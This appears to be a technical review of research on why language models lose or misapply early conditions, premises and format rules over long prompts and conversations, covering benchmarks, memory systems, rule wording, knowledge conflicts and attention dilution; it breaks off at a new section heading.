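In the version published in 2026, Laban and colleagues report that aptitude fell by 15% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still combine the pieces on a good run, but their bad runs were much worse. Performance fell even though the conversations gave models an advantage, since a model could make an attempt at every turn and was scored on the best one.

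Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to premature answers. After four messages, the model has been told that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so it may answer three hours. When the next message mentions the melting, the model has to revise that answer, and models tend to rely too heavily on their earlier answers. If it sticks to three hours, it has neglected the newest condition. Better memory for early text wouldn't fix this failure to combine the conditions.

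Models can also lose an early piece before the last one arrives. The control can't separate this from a failure to assemble the pieces, because giving them in a single list removes both problems. But performance fell even in two-turn conversations, when the model had very little to remember. On StateTrack-Bench, where the rule is complete from the start, average performance barely declines over twelve turns. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it suggests that assembling the pieces is a large part of the problem.

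Newer models do somewhat better. When Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The 33% is probably an average, as the 39% was, although the headline presents it as a maximum. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

These results matter most to the researcher if she spreads her premise over several messages, for example by starting with "the company has found a fault" and mentioning only after item 10 that the customers know. If a heading above the first item states the complete premise, the model doesn't have to piece it together, so the results are weak evidence that it would lose the heading.

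### Twelve facts over 200 turns

*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) found no forgetting in one long test. The conversation opens with 12 facts or rules, such as a project's codename or an order never to reveal a secret key. Every later user message contains 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text, some of it contradicting the facts. The model then has to summarise the conversation or answer a question that depends on the opening facts or rules. GPT-4o still had all 12 right at around turn 140, when Ma and Liu stopped the test for lack of time, and a DeepSeek model had all 12 right at turn 200.

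This is good evidence against the idea that models inevitably forget early text in long conversations, but it is much less informative about whether they keep applying it. Ma and Liu describe the test as mostly one of retrieval, and the model usually has to repeat the codename. GPT-4o also often restated the facts word for word in its summaries, so at turn 140 it could copy them from turn 139 rather than from much earlier in the conversation.

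Those summaries may have mattered even more for DeepSeek. At that length, 200 messages total 107,000 to 213,000 tokens, not counting replies. Ma and Liu estimate about 500 tokens per turn and assume that DeepSeek's context window was large enough. If it wasn't, the opening message was no longer in the window by the end, and the facts were still there only because the model kept repeating them.

GPT-4o also resisted a change to the facts. When the user said to rename the project, it pointed out the original codename and asked for clarification. Ma and Liu count this in its favour because the new name was meant as a distraction, but the same response would be less helpful to a user who really wanted to rename the project.

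In another experiment in the same study, GPT-4o wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay and listed five challenges in AI alignment when asked for at least eight. Those instructions were in the prompt it was answering, with no long conversation in between. The study is small and its models are old, but its results fit the view that recall can be nearly perfect while compliance is poor. They don't support the idea that compliance gets worse as the distance between an instruction and the response grows.

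### When the condition is no longer in the text

Like compaction, which summarises a long conversation, a memory system can delete a condition. Many AI agents rely on memory systems, which condense past conversations into short notes and later put the relevant notes into the prompt. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a qualifying condition survives this process. One of its tasks briefly describes a character who does something only under a certain condition. For example, Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. Later, the user says that Sylas has been meditating, not negotiating, and asks whether he would draw a map now. The right answer is no, but a system that has stored only "Sylas draws elaborate maps" will point the model towards yes.

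Losing the condition often led to vague answers. Thorne, another character, builds miniature automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored notes mentioned the automatons and his motivation chart, but not the threshold. When the user asked whether Thorne would start one at 5 out of 10, the model replied that he probably wouldn't begin a full new build but might tinker. In a yes-or-no evaluation, a model without the threshold would have to guess.

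When Garg and colleagues spread each rule over three separate sentences in a harder version of the task, all four memory systems they tested altered the rules or dropped essential details. Using a stronger model inside the memory system generally didn't help. Storing every conversation word for word did comparatively well on these rules, since it leaves nothing out. But it was among the most expensive methods and did worse on tasks that required combining scattered facts.

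Each wrong answer goes into one of four categories: the system never stored the information, dropped a detail when summarising, failed to retrieve the note, or supplied a correct note that the answering model misused. Almost none of the wrong answers on these rules fell into the last category. That looks like the opposite of StateTrack-Bench, where most failures occurred with the rule intact. The tests differ, though, because a memory system places its notes in the same prompt as the question, as in the "beside" arm, so a condition that survives is easy to apply.

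Even some of the errors in that last category look like lost conditions. In one example, a terrier called Nacho barks at passers-by for four minutes only when he is on the upstairs balcony. The retrieved note said that he "usually" begins there, which allows for exceptions. When the user said that Nacho was downstairs, the model answered that he would probably bark. Garg and colleagues attributed this to faulty reasoning, but the answer was a fair reading of the note. They blamed the memory system in a similar case, where a cat watches birds only from the kitchen windowsill and the system noted merely that she is often drawn to it.

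A single changed word could have the same effect on the questionnaire. If an agent's software condensed the heading to "The company usually tells its customers about faults", the model would fluently restate the wrong premise in a recall test.

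## Which conditions are lost most easily?

Some conditions seem easier to lose than others, but two studies of format rules disagree about which. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, reports that models break prohibitions more often as a conversation goes on but keep meeting requirements. In one model, compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while a required incident number appeared every time. Mittal, who added tasks to prompts instead of turns to conversations, found that compliance with prohibitions held up well and that compliance fell most for requirements about how a response ends. Both studies used programs to check the rules, so lenient or strict judge models can't explain the disagreement.

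### Prohibitions and requirements

In Gamage's test, the model helps a software team investigate a fault in a web application. At turn 2 it reads a policy file with eight rules, three about what every response must contain and five about what no response may contain. The user keeps asking it to continue the investigation, then asks for a detailed summary of the incident at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. A program checks that summary against all eight rules.

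The study covers 12 models but has separate figures for each rule in only four of them, mostly from 30 conversations at each depth. One of the four, Gemma 4 31B, broke no rule at any depth in the basic version of the test. The percentage of summaries that followed each rule in the other three was:

| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 | Mistral Large 3, turn 25 | Nemotron 120B, turn 5 | Nemotron 120B, turn 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 | Qwen 3.5, turn 25 |
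|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End with a set tag | 100 | 100 | 43 | 87 | 47 | 33 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 | 57 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 37 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 | 20 | 77 | 63 | 60 | 10 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 53 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| No headers | 100 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No first person | 100 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |
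| No "however" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The ban on bullet points accounts for most of the decline. Gamage presents Mistral's falling compliance with this ban as a decline across prohibitions generally, but its average compliance with all five prohibitions was 95% at turn 5 and 80% at turn 16. The average fell to 71% at turn 25, partly because Mistral was also following the ban on code blocks less often. In Nemotron and Qwen, compliance with the other four prohibitions stayed at 90% or more at every depth.

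Models sometimes failed to follow requirements too. Qwen left out the closing tag in more than half of its summaries at every depth, and Nemotron often missed each of the three requirements at turn 5 but did better later. Averaged over the six depths, Nemotron followed 91% of prohibitions and 84% of requirements, and Qwen followed 85% and 79%. Mistral followed requirements more often than prohibitions, at 99% and 82%.

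Qwen's omission of the tag is consistent with Mittal's results. Adding one maths problem to a prompt lowered compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 points in DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 points in both o4-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words fell by at most 11 points. Each kind of rule appeared in only six prompts, so a single prompt that failed in all three runs would account for a 17-point drop. An added task also makes it unclear where the response should end, as with the rap song that had to finish with "Peace!". An incident summary has one obvious ending, so Qwen's failures are better evidence that closing requirements are easily lost. But Qwen was already omitting the tag at turn 5, so it mostly ignored the rule from the start rather than gradually losing it.

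Models may lose a rule more easily when it goes against a stronger habit. This would explain both results, but it is an inference, since neither study measured habits. Models often use bullet points in technical summaries and code blocks when quoting logs, but they have little reason to write "I" or "however" in an incident report. Similarly, a model usually stops once it has finished the content, and a closing tag requires it to continue.

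Some of the results don't fit this explanation. Although long summaries often have headers, the models mostly obeyed the ban on them. Having a substitute doesn't explain this, because the models could replace bullets with numbers, as the policy file required, just as easily as they could replace a header with a line of bold text. Models also followed Mittal's ban on commas well, even though ordinary English needs them.

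To test the idea, a researcher would need to know how often the models use bullets or "however" when no rule forbids them, because a model can comply with a prohibition simply because it was unlikely to break it. Suppose, using invented baselines, that Qwen used bullets in 95% of summaries without the rule and "however" in 2%. Its 60% compliance with the bullet rule at turn 5 would mean that bullet use fell from 95% to 40%, a condition effect of 55 points. The effect of the "however" rule would be only 2 points, even with perfect compliance.

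The models' own earlier responses could also produce the pattern. Each response that contains the incident number or a forbidden bullet gives the model another example to copy. Gamage acknowledges that the design can't separate this from the effect of a longer context. Later summaries may also be longer, because there is more investigation to summarise, and a longer summary has more chances to include the single bullet that breaks the rule.

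A second version of the test added descriptions of 20 unneeded tools, or roughly 10,000 tokens. Among the prohibitions, the added text mainly reduced compliance with the one that was already followed least. At turn 5, Qwen followed the bullet rule 60% of the time without the descriptions and 10% with them, but it still followed the other four prohibitions 100% of the time.

In *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a much broader test of single responses, every model tested followed prohibitions more often than rules that set any other kind of limit, such as a minimum or an exact amount. GPT-4.1, for example, followed 76% of prohibitions but only 37% of rules that set an exact amount. This test also had no comparison condition without the rules, so some of the prohibitions may have been easy to obey by accident. Still, the results don't support the idea that prohibitions are fragile in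 general.

### The same rule in different words

Most of these comparisons don't vary the wording of a rule, so an apparent difference between two kinds of rule could come from phrasing. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much phrasing can matter by giving 13 models 100 short tasks, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and changing only the sentence that stated the length. Each model answered every version three times. The table leaves out two Gemini models, whose saved answers almost never had the right length.

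| Wording | Answers with the right length (%) |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1 |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9 |

The worst wording scored about 20 points below the plain instruction. In a further set of phrasings, the worst was "Use no word count except N", which scored 18.7%, 30 points below the plain instruction.

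Negative wording can't be the whole cause, since "Do not fail to answer" did as well as the plain form. Nine models were given an affirmative sentence that put the number at the end: "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." Their compliance fell from 54.9% with the plain form to 36.7%, close to their 33.8% with the worst wording in the table.

Misleading instructions don't explain all the differences either. Five people read the six forms in the table, and for each form, at least 90% of their judgements were that it required exactly N words. All five also read "Your answer should have no length other than N words" that way, but the models complied with it 12 points less often than with the plain form.

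Whether a positive instruction or one that used "avoid" worked better depended on the rule. When an answer had to contain a keyword exactly once, compliance across six models was 77% with the positive instruction and 44% with "avoid". With "avoid", the models usually failed by leaving the keyword out, perhaps because they read the instruction as a ban on the word. When the answer had to consist only of valid JSON, a format for structured data, compliance was 13% with the positive instruction and 21% with "avoid".

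These differences are as large as many of the differences between kinds of rule, so testing one wording of each kind is a weak basis for ranking the kinds. The wording can also change how models rank. With "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first to fifth among the 11 models, and about a quarter of model pairs changed order.

The study covers only format and content rules that a program can check, and rewording a premise might have a much smaller effect. The researcher could test this by running part of her questionnaire with two equivalent headings, such as "Assume the company has already told its customers about the fault" and "Assume the customers already know about the fault from the company". If the retention rates differed, she couldn't attribute either rate to the premise alone.

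### Which part of the response a rule covers

Wen and colleagues also sorted rules by whether they cover the whole response or only parts of it, such as certain sentences or paragraphs. Their test set has 1,000 instructions, and the full collection averages nearly five rules per instruction. This table shows the percentage of rules that four models followed, with a last column for a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers trained on similar instructions.

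| Scope | Example | Seed-2.0-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global: the whole response | Write exactly three paragraphs. | 75.1 | 71.5 | 62.5 | 53.7 | 67.2 |
| Traversal: every part of one kind | Each paragraph has at most three sentences. | 59.8 | 56.6 | 49.2 | 40.8 | 57.1 |
| Position: a part in a certain place | The first sentence contains "summary". | 70.8 | 60.8 | 49.0 | 39.5 | 61.0 |
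| Condition: parts that meet a test | Sentences with "however" have at most 20 words. | 63.5 | 61.0 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 60.1 |
| Nested: one selection inside another | The last sentence of every paragraph is a question. | 64.9 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 32.7 | 61.2 |

Every model did best on global rules. Nested rules were hardest for most of the untrained models, but Seed-2.0-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on traversal rules. Strict scoring probably explains part of the traversal result, because one bad paragraph breaks a rule about every paragraph. The rules in the five groups also require different things, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of scope.

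The models tested by Goldstein and colleagues mostly did worse on rules for the whole response than on rules for one section, which seems to contradict these results. But their prompts listed each section rule under the name of its section, so the model didn't have to work out where it applied. To follow a rule about "sentences with 'however'", a model has to keep checking whether the rule applies to what it is writing. Finding the right part of the response may therefore be harder than obeying a rule with wide scope, although neither study tested this directly.

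Condition scopes resemble the if-then rules in StateTrack-Bench. A model could follow the example rule in the table by never writing "however", so success wouldn't always show that it had applied the condition.

Training narrowed the differences between scopes. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 17,000 instructions and gave it partial credit for near misses:

Credit for one measurement = exp(−3 × size of the miss ÷ size of the target)

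A paragraph with four sentences instead of exactly five would earn a score of exp(−3 × 1/5), or 0.55, where all-or-nothing scoring would give it zero. After training, compliance with nested rules rose by 28.5 points and compliance with global rules by 13.5. The same judge model scored the responses in training and in the test, so some of this gain could come from the model learning what the judge accepts. However, on IFBench, a separate benchmark with rules that a program can check, the share of the model's responses that followed every rule also rose, from 31% to 54%.

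The researcher's heading is closest to a traversal rule, since it applies to each of forty items. The items are numbered, so it should be easier to see where the heading applies than to find every sentence with "however". The *ScopeIF* rules cover only checkable features such as length, format and required words, so they can't show how well a model applies a premise to each item.

### Premises that contradict learned knowledge

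A hypothetical premise, unlike a format rule, may require the model to replace a fact and work out what follows. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", the model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

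A language model can mishandle a counterfactual premise in two opposite ways. It can ignore the premise, for example by answering "France" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, even though the prompt supposes that the tower is in another country. It can also apply a premise to questions that don't depend on it, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Canada when the prompt supposes only that New York is there.

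Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes. Each prompt asked the model to assume that one event caused another, then asked about a possible consequence. Some of these assumptions were supposed to change the answer, unlike the premises in FramingQA. The accuracy figures below are approximate and exclude a version of GPT-4o with extra training.

| Relation to learned knowledge | Premise | Question | Accuracy |
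|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms it | Excessive rain causes flooding. | Does excessive rain cause damage to infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds to it | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts it | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | About 50% |
| Has nothing to do with the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks. | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

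The models did no better than chance (50%) when the premise contradicted what they had learned. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. Training it on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy to about 90% when the premise added information, but helped only slightly when the premise contradicted what it had learned.

The 50% is hard to interpret, though. If every question were a discriminating item, a model that ignored the premise completely would score close to 0%, because its learned answer would always be wrong. A score of 50% could mean that the model applied the premise about half the time, or that many questions weren't discriminating. Some intended answers are also debatable. A careful reader could accept that rain expands deserts and still doubt that it helps cacti grow. The standard prompt also included an invitation to extrapolate beyond the given context,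 which could encourage the model to use ordinary knowledge instead.

The evidence that models over-apply a premise comes mainly from much smaller models, which Yamin and colleagues trained from scratch on an invented network of facts. When they later trained these models on hypothetical questions, the models quickly learned to repeat whatever name appeared in the premise. That worked when the premise contained the answer, but the models never did well when the premise was irrelevant, even though a third of the training examples were of that type. Mixing hypothetical questions into the training from the beginning brought accuracy close to 100% on every type of question. A transformer can therefore learn to apply a premise selectively, at least when it is trained on a small, invented set of facts.

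The same extra training also made the small Llama 3.1 8B worse at handling irrelevant premises, whereas GPT-5 handled them almost perfectly without it. In the questionnaire, a model that applied the heading too broadly would wrongly answer "no" to item 36, about the rival firm. These results suggest that a large model is less likely to make that mistake than to ignore a premise that contradicts its knowledge. But item 36 is harder than a question about rain after a premise about fatty food, because the rival firm has the same fault and so looks relevant to the heading.

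### When models almost always follow the context

In other circumstances, models readily abandon what they have learned. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 factual questions together with false statements, such as a sentence naming the wrong director of a film. In one version, the model saw only the false sentence and the question. In another, the model first answered the question, and the user then presented the false sentence in a later turn as a new source that disagreed. The study used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was.

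For 100 of the questions, the prompt also said which source to use. One version allowed only the document, meaning the false sentence. The other asked for the model's own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The percentage of answers that followed the false sentence was:

| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, well known | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, well known | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
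|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 100.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 100.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 100.0 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 100.0 | 50.6 |

When given only the sentence, four of the five models followed it at least 94% of the time, even on well-known subjects. All the models except Gemini followed it less often when they had already answered, especially if the subject was well known. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies gave neither answer, so its low figures don't mean that it usually defended its first answer.

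The earlier answer had little effect on Claude and GPT-5.5 unless it was a real turn in the conversation. When the user described the model's earlier answer in a single message, Claude still followed the false sentence 94% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%.

Telling the models which source to use made the largest difference. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence in every case when told to use only the document, and in 6% of cases when told to use its own knowledge. The warning about errors probably contributed to that gap. DeepSeek and Llama followed the instruction to use their own knowledge much less reliably.

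These results look very different from Yamin and colleagues' 50%, but the tasks differ. The false sentence contains the answer, so the model can copy the director's name. A premise about rain and deserts doesn't contain the answer to a question about cacti, so the model has to combine it with something it already knows. The models also differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the task. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can accept a false statement when asked about it directly but fail to work out what follows from it.

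A condition may also be lost more easily when the surrounding text doesn't fit it. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier studies. Models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time in the first and followed the document about 96% of the time in the second. The first study swapped names in existing passages, so the rest of the text still fitted the original fact, while the second used newly written passages that supported the false claim throughout. That difference is a plausible explanation for the results, but the new experiments didn't vary how well the text fitted together. The possibility is still a reason to avoid questionnaire details that make sense only if the customers don't know about the fault, such as a manager worrying about what will happen when they find out.

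Among the results on kinds of condition, those on knowledge conflicts are the most relevant to hypothetical framings, because they test whether a statement in the prompt changes the substance of an answer. Yamin and colleagues' questions are the closer match because they ask for consequences, while the study using false sentences mainly shows that a model can accept a statement it would otherwise reject. Neither study put the premise far from the question or followed it with dozens of items. Their failures show models ignoring a premise close to the question, but they don't show whether a longer prompt would make this worse.

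The heading about the faulty product conflicts with the familiar advice that someone who discovers a hidden fault should speak up, but it contradicts no fact that a model has learned, because the company is invented. The conflict with that advice is stronger for Dana's question than for one about whether the call centre should expect more calls. The researcher should include both kinds of item, place the heading beside each, and compare the condition effects.

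## Why would a transformer lose an early condition?

The heading about the faulty product is still in the context window when the model reaches Dana's question. If the model has stopped applying it, the cause must be in how the network uses the text. Possible causes include competition from other text, a bias towards certain positions, the model's imitation of its own earlier mistakes, and habits learned in training. An explanation has causal support if changing the supposed cause changes the answers. This support is clearest for imitation of mistakes, and there is some for competition in document search. None of the experiments below uses a premise that applies to a series of questions, so these are only candidate explanations for the questionnaire.

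### Competition for attention

Attention weights add up to one, so every token added to a prompt competes with the heading. A simple calculation shows how quickly the heading's share could fall. Each of the attention operations that a layer runs in parallel is called a head. Suppose that one head gives n other tokens the same score, s, and gives each of the condition's m tokens a higher score, s + a. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

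Share = m·exp(s + a) / (m·exp(s + a) + n·exp(s)) = m·exp(a) / (m·exp(a) + n)

The common score s cancels, so only the condition's advantage, a, matters. With m = 20 condition tokens and a = 3, m·exp(a) is about 402.

| Other tokens | Condition's share of attention |
|---|---|
| 500 | 45% |
| 1,300 (about the length of the questionnaire) | 24% |
| 20,000 | 2% |

Researchers call this dilution. The calculation is a simplified model of one attention head, whereas a real network has many heads and gives each token its own score. A head can also offset dilution by widening the gaps between its scores. An advantage of 6.7 instead of 3 would keep the condition's share at 45% with 20,000 other tokens.

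Even in the toy model, dilution can't explain much of a decline within the questionnaire. The verdicts between slots 2 and 38 might add 150 tokens, which would lower the heading's share from 24% to 22%. Dilution could make a heading at the top weaker than one beside an item, but the difference should be nearly the same at every slot.

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposed sharpening attention by multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the prompt's length. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found in a simplified model that this rate of scaling keeps attention selective as prompts grow, and uses the result to justify the scaling in the Qwen models. In the toy model, scaling this way as the prompt grows from 500 to 20,000 tokens would leave the condition with 11% of the attention instead of 2%. The right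 amount of sharpening may also differ between heads, as *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues.

Sharpening may matter less at lengths familiar from training. In the 2022 study's translation tests, sharpening helped a model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens translate longer ones, but it made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a small model they had trained to find the document that answers a query. As the collection grew from 500 documents (about 45,000 tokens) to 10,000 (about a million tokens), the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 91% to 1%, and the model's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

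Further tests changed how the documents competed. Accuracy on 10,000 documents was about 17% when scores grew with the logarithm of the collection's size, and 18.8% when the later layers could use only the 256 highest-scoring documents. These results are causal evidence that dilution can make a model miss relevant text.

Dilution doesn't explain the whole decline. A conventional search model, which processes each document separately, also fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, presumably because a larger collection contains more plausible wrong documents. Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model with no special training for the task, fell about as far, from 95.0% to 16.2%. With 45,000 tokens in the prompt, about 35 times the length of the questionnaire, the small model still drew most of that layer's output from the right document.

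If the condition had the same effect in the "alone" and "filler" versions of Dana's question, the researcher could rule out dilution as an important cause at that length.

### What attention weights leave out

A large attention weight doesn't prove that a token influenced the answer. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) points out that a layer's output also depends on the token's value vector and on how the layer transforms it, which raw weights can miss. Later layers may also make little use of that output.

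Models often give a lot of attention to the first few tokens, whatever they are. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks, because they absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Heavy attention to the start of a prompt is therefore poor evidence that the model is using a heading there. *FocuSFT* (2026) found that after standard fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task), only 13.5% of attention went to the content of a 4,096-token sample. A modified form of training raised this to 41.4%.

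Text that gets a small attention weight can also have a strong influence on the answer. In the document-search experiment, scaling the scores raised the right document's share of one layer's attention from 0.18% to only 1.9%, yet accuracy rose from almost zero to about 17%. The influence can also be indirect. The tokens in Dana's question can draw on the heading as the network processes them, so the model could later get the premise from those tokens without attending to the heading.

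### Why position matters

Causal masking, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, favours early text once a network has more than one layer. Suppose a prompt has three tokens and each token gives equal weight to every token it can attend to. After one layer, the first token contains only its own information, the second is an equal mix of the first two, and the third is an equal mix of all three. After a second layer of the same averaging, the third token gets 61% of its information from the first, 28% from the second and 11% from itself.

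Other parts of the network favour recent text. Residual connections add each layer's output to what a token already holds, so the last token keeps much of its own information. Position encodings represent where tokens are. One kind, ALiBi, subtracts from the attention score a penalty that grows with distance. Another, RoPE, rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the score depends on the distance between them and tends to favour nearby text.

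Herasimchyk and colleagues combined these effects in a mathematical model of how information moves through the layers. The model usually predicted that influence would follow the same U-shape as accuracy in *Lost in the Middle*. Its predictions closely matched the influence they measured across 30 combinations of language model and dataset.

The U-shape may exist before any training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, gave a 24-layer Qwen2 network random weights and measured how strongly a small change in each input token would affect the last token's final representation. The effect was large at the start and end of a 2,048-token text and small in the middle. Removing the position encoding barely changed the curve. Ordinary training increased the ratio of the peaks to the middle from about 100 to 1,000.

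Chowdhury calls the weak middle "a structural inevitability", but his results for a trained network come from one model with half a billion parameters. He acknowledges that sensitivity to a small change isn't the same as accuracy. Training also produced sharp peaks in sensitivity at the boundaries between documents, so a network can learn to be more sensitive to some places in the middle.

This research gives little reason to expect a model to lose a condition in the first line, which fits McMillan's finding that a coding rule worked at least as well at the top of a file as elsewhere. A heading that follows a long system prompt or document could be more at risk because it is in the middle of the context. The researcher could test this by adding neutral text above the heading while keeping its distance from the items the same. If the condition effect didn't change, position within the prompt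 would be an unlikely cause.

Older evidence from conversations shows early text losing attention. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 followed their system prompts noticeably less within eight rounds. They also tracked one attention head in a smaller Llama 2 model over 12 conversations. The share of that head's attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply between replies.

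Simple dilution doesn't explain the pattern. If attention were spread evenly over all earlier tokens, the share going to an early condition would fall smoothly with each new token. For the questionnaire, the pattern suggests that attention to the heading might hold steady through forty verdicts in one response, but would be more likely to drop if the researcher sent the items in separate messages.

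Li and colleagues report only that attention and compliance fell together, but they also tested an intervention. They raised the system prompt's share of attention from p to p^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This made Llama 2 70B follow its system prompt better, though stronger versions lowered its score on a general knowledge test. More attention to an instruction can therefore increase compliance. This doesn't prove that fading attention caused the original decline, since a boost might also help a model that was ignoring the instruction for another reason.

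### The model's own answers as examples

By item 31, the text the model is continuing includes thirty of its own verdicts. If an earlier verdict doesn't reflect the heading, the model may follow it as an example. Early verdicts that do reflect the heading could reinforce it in the same way.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-conditioning. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each addition separately, so the model didn't lose marks for starting from a wrong total.

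The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was. Only the content of the history changed, so this is good evidence that mistakes cause more mistakes, an effect called self-conditioning. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history had no errors, so length also caused some of the decline. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but models that reasoned in writing before answering were largely unaffected. A researcher who turns off reasoning to control the order of answers may therefore make self-conditioning more likely.

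The effect of a long run also depends on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models could keep a counter that rose by one each turn over runs as long as those in which models lost the running total in Sinha's task. The counter needed no dictionary or two-digit addition.

Occasional mistakes are likely in a long battery even without self-conditioning. If a model has an independent chance p of getting each step right, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistakes is:

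H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate at each step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 95% accuracy, that falls to about 14 steps. A model that applied the heading correctly to 99% of items would have a 33% chance of at least one lapse in forty items. Self-conditioning would make further lapses more likely after the first, so lapses would cluster in some responses.

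The comparison with arithmetic has limits, because many items, like the one about deleting the test records, have the same right answer with or without the heading, so thirty verdicts on them would give the model no example of ignoring it. The researcher could write two versions of the first thirty verdicts, one that follows the heading and one that ignores it, and ask about Dana after each. If the model gave the same advice both times, its earlier verdicts probably didn't cause the loss.

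### Where instructions appear in training

A model might also apply a distant condition poorly because its training rarely required it to. In Alpaca, a widely used instruction fine-tuning dataset from 2023, each example has one instruction, any input it needs, and one response. The instruction is usually close to the text it applies to, so such examples do little to train a model to apply one sentence to forty questions. Li and colleagues similarly attribute drift in conversations to training mostly on continuing text and single exchanges.

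*Instruction Position Matters in Sequence Generation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), an early test of instruction position, compares two versions of BLOOMZ and LLaMA models fine-tuned on translation and summarisation. One version of each model was trained with the instruction before the input, and the other with it after. The paper scores their outputs with BLEU and ROUGE-1, which measure how closely the wording matches a reference text.

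| Measure | Instruction first | Instruction last |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, LLaMA 7B (BLEU) | 23.8 | 30.5 |
| English to Chinese, LLaMA 13B (BLEU) | 32.6 | 33.0 |
| News summaries, BLOOMZ 3B (ROUGE-1) | 35.4 | 38.9 |
| News summaries, LLaMA 7B (ROUGE-1) | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Translations that people judged unfaithful | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Putting the instruction last usually helped, but the gain was often small. On another set of translations between German and English, the 13-billion-parameter model did slightly worse or no better with the instruction last. Liu and colleagues also found that models gave the instruction more attention when it came last, but they averaged attention over all heads and layers, so this finding does little to explain the improvement.

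Their theoretical argument is weaker. They use Bayes' theorem to argue that placing the instruction last puts more emphasis on following it. But the theorem gives a response the same probability whether the instruction comes before or after the input. The difference in emphasis comes from their approximations and the order in which they expand the formula.

The experiment is causal evidence that the format affects the output, at least in small models from 2023. It can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the instruction's position during the test, because each model was trained and tested in the same format. Separating them would require testing each model in both formats. If training were the cause, a model trained with the instruction first should do better with it first than last.

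Newer training data may have reduced the problem. In Goldstein and colleagues' experiments, training on rules with wide scope greatly improved compliance with similar rules. Training could also help models follow a premise that applies to a long series of test items, but the experiments didn't include any such premises.

### Inside an if-then rule

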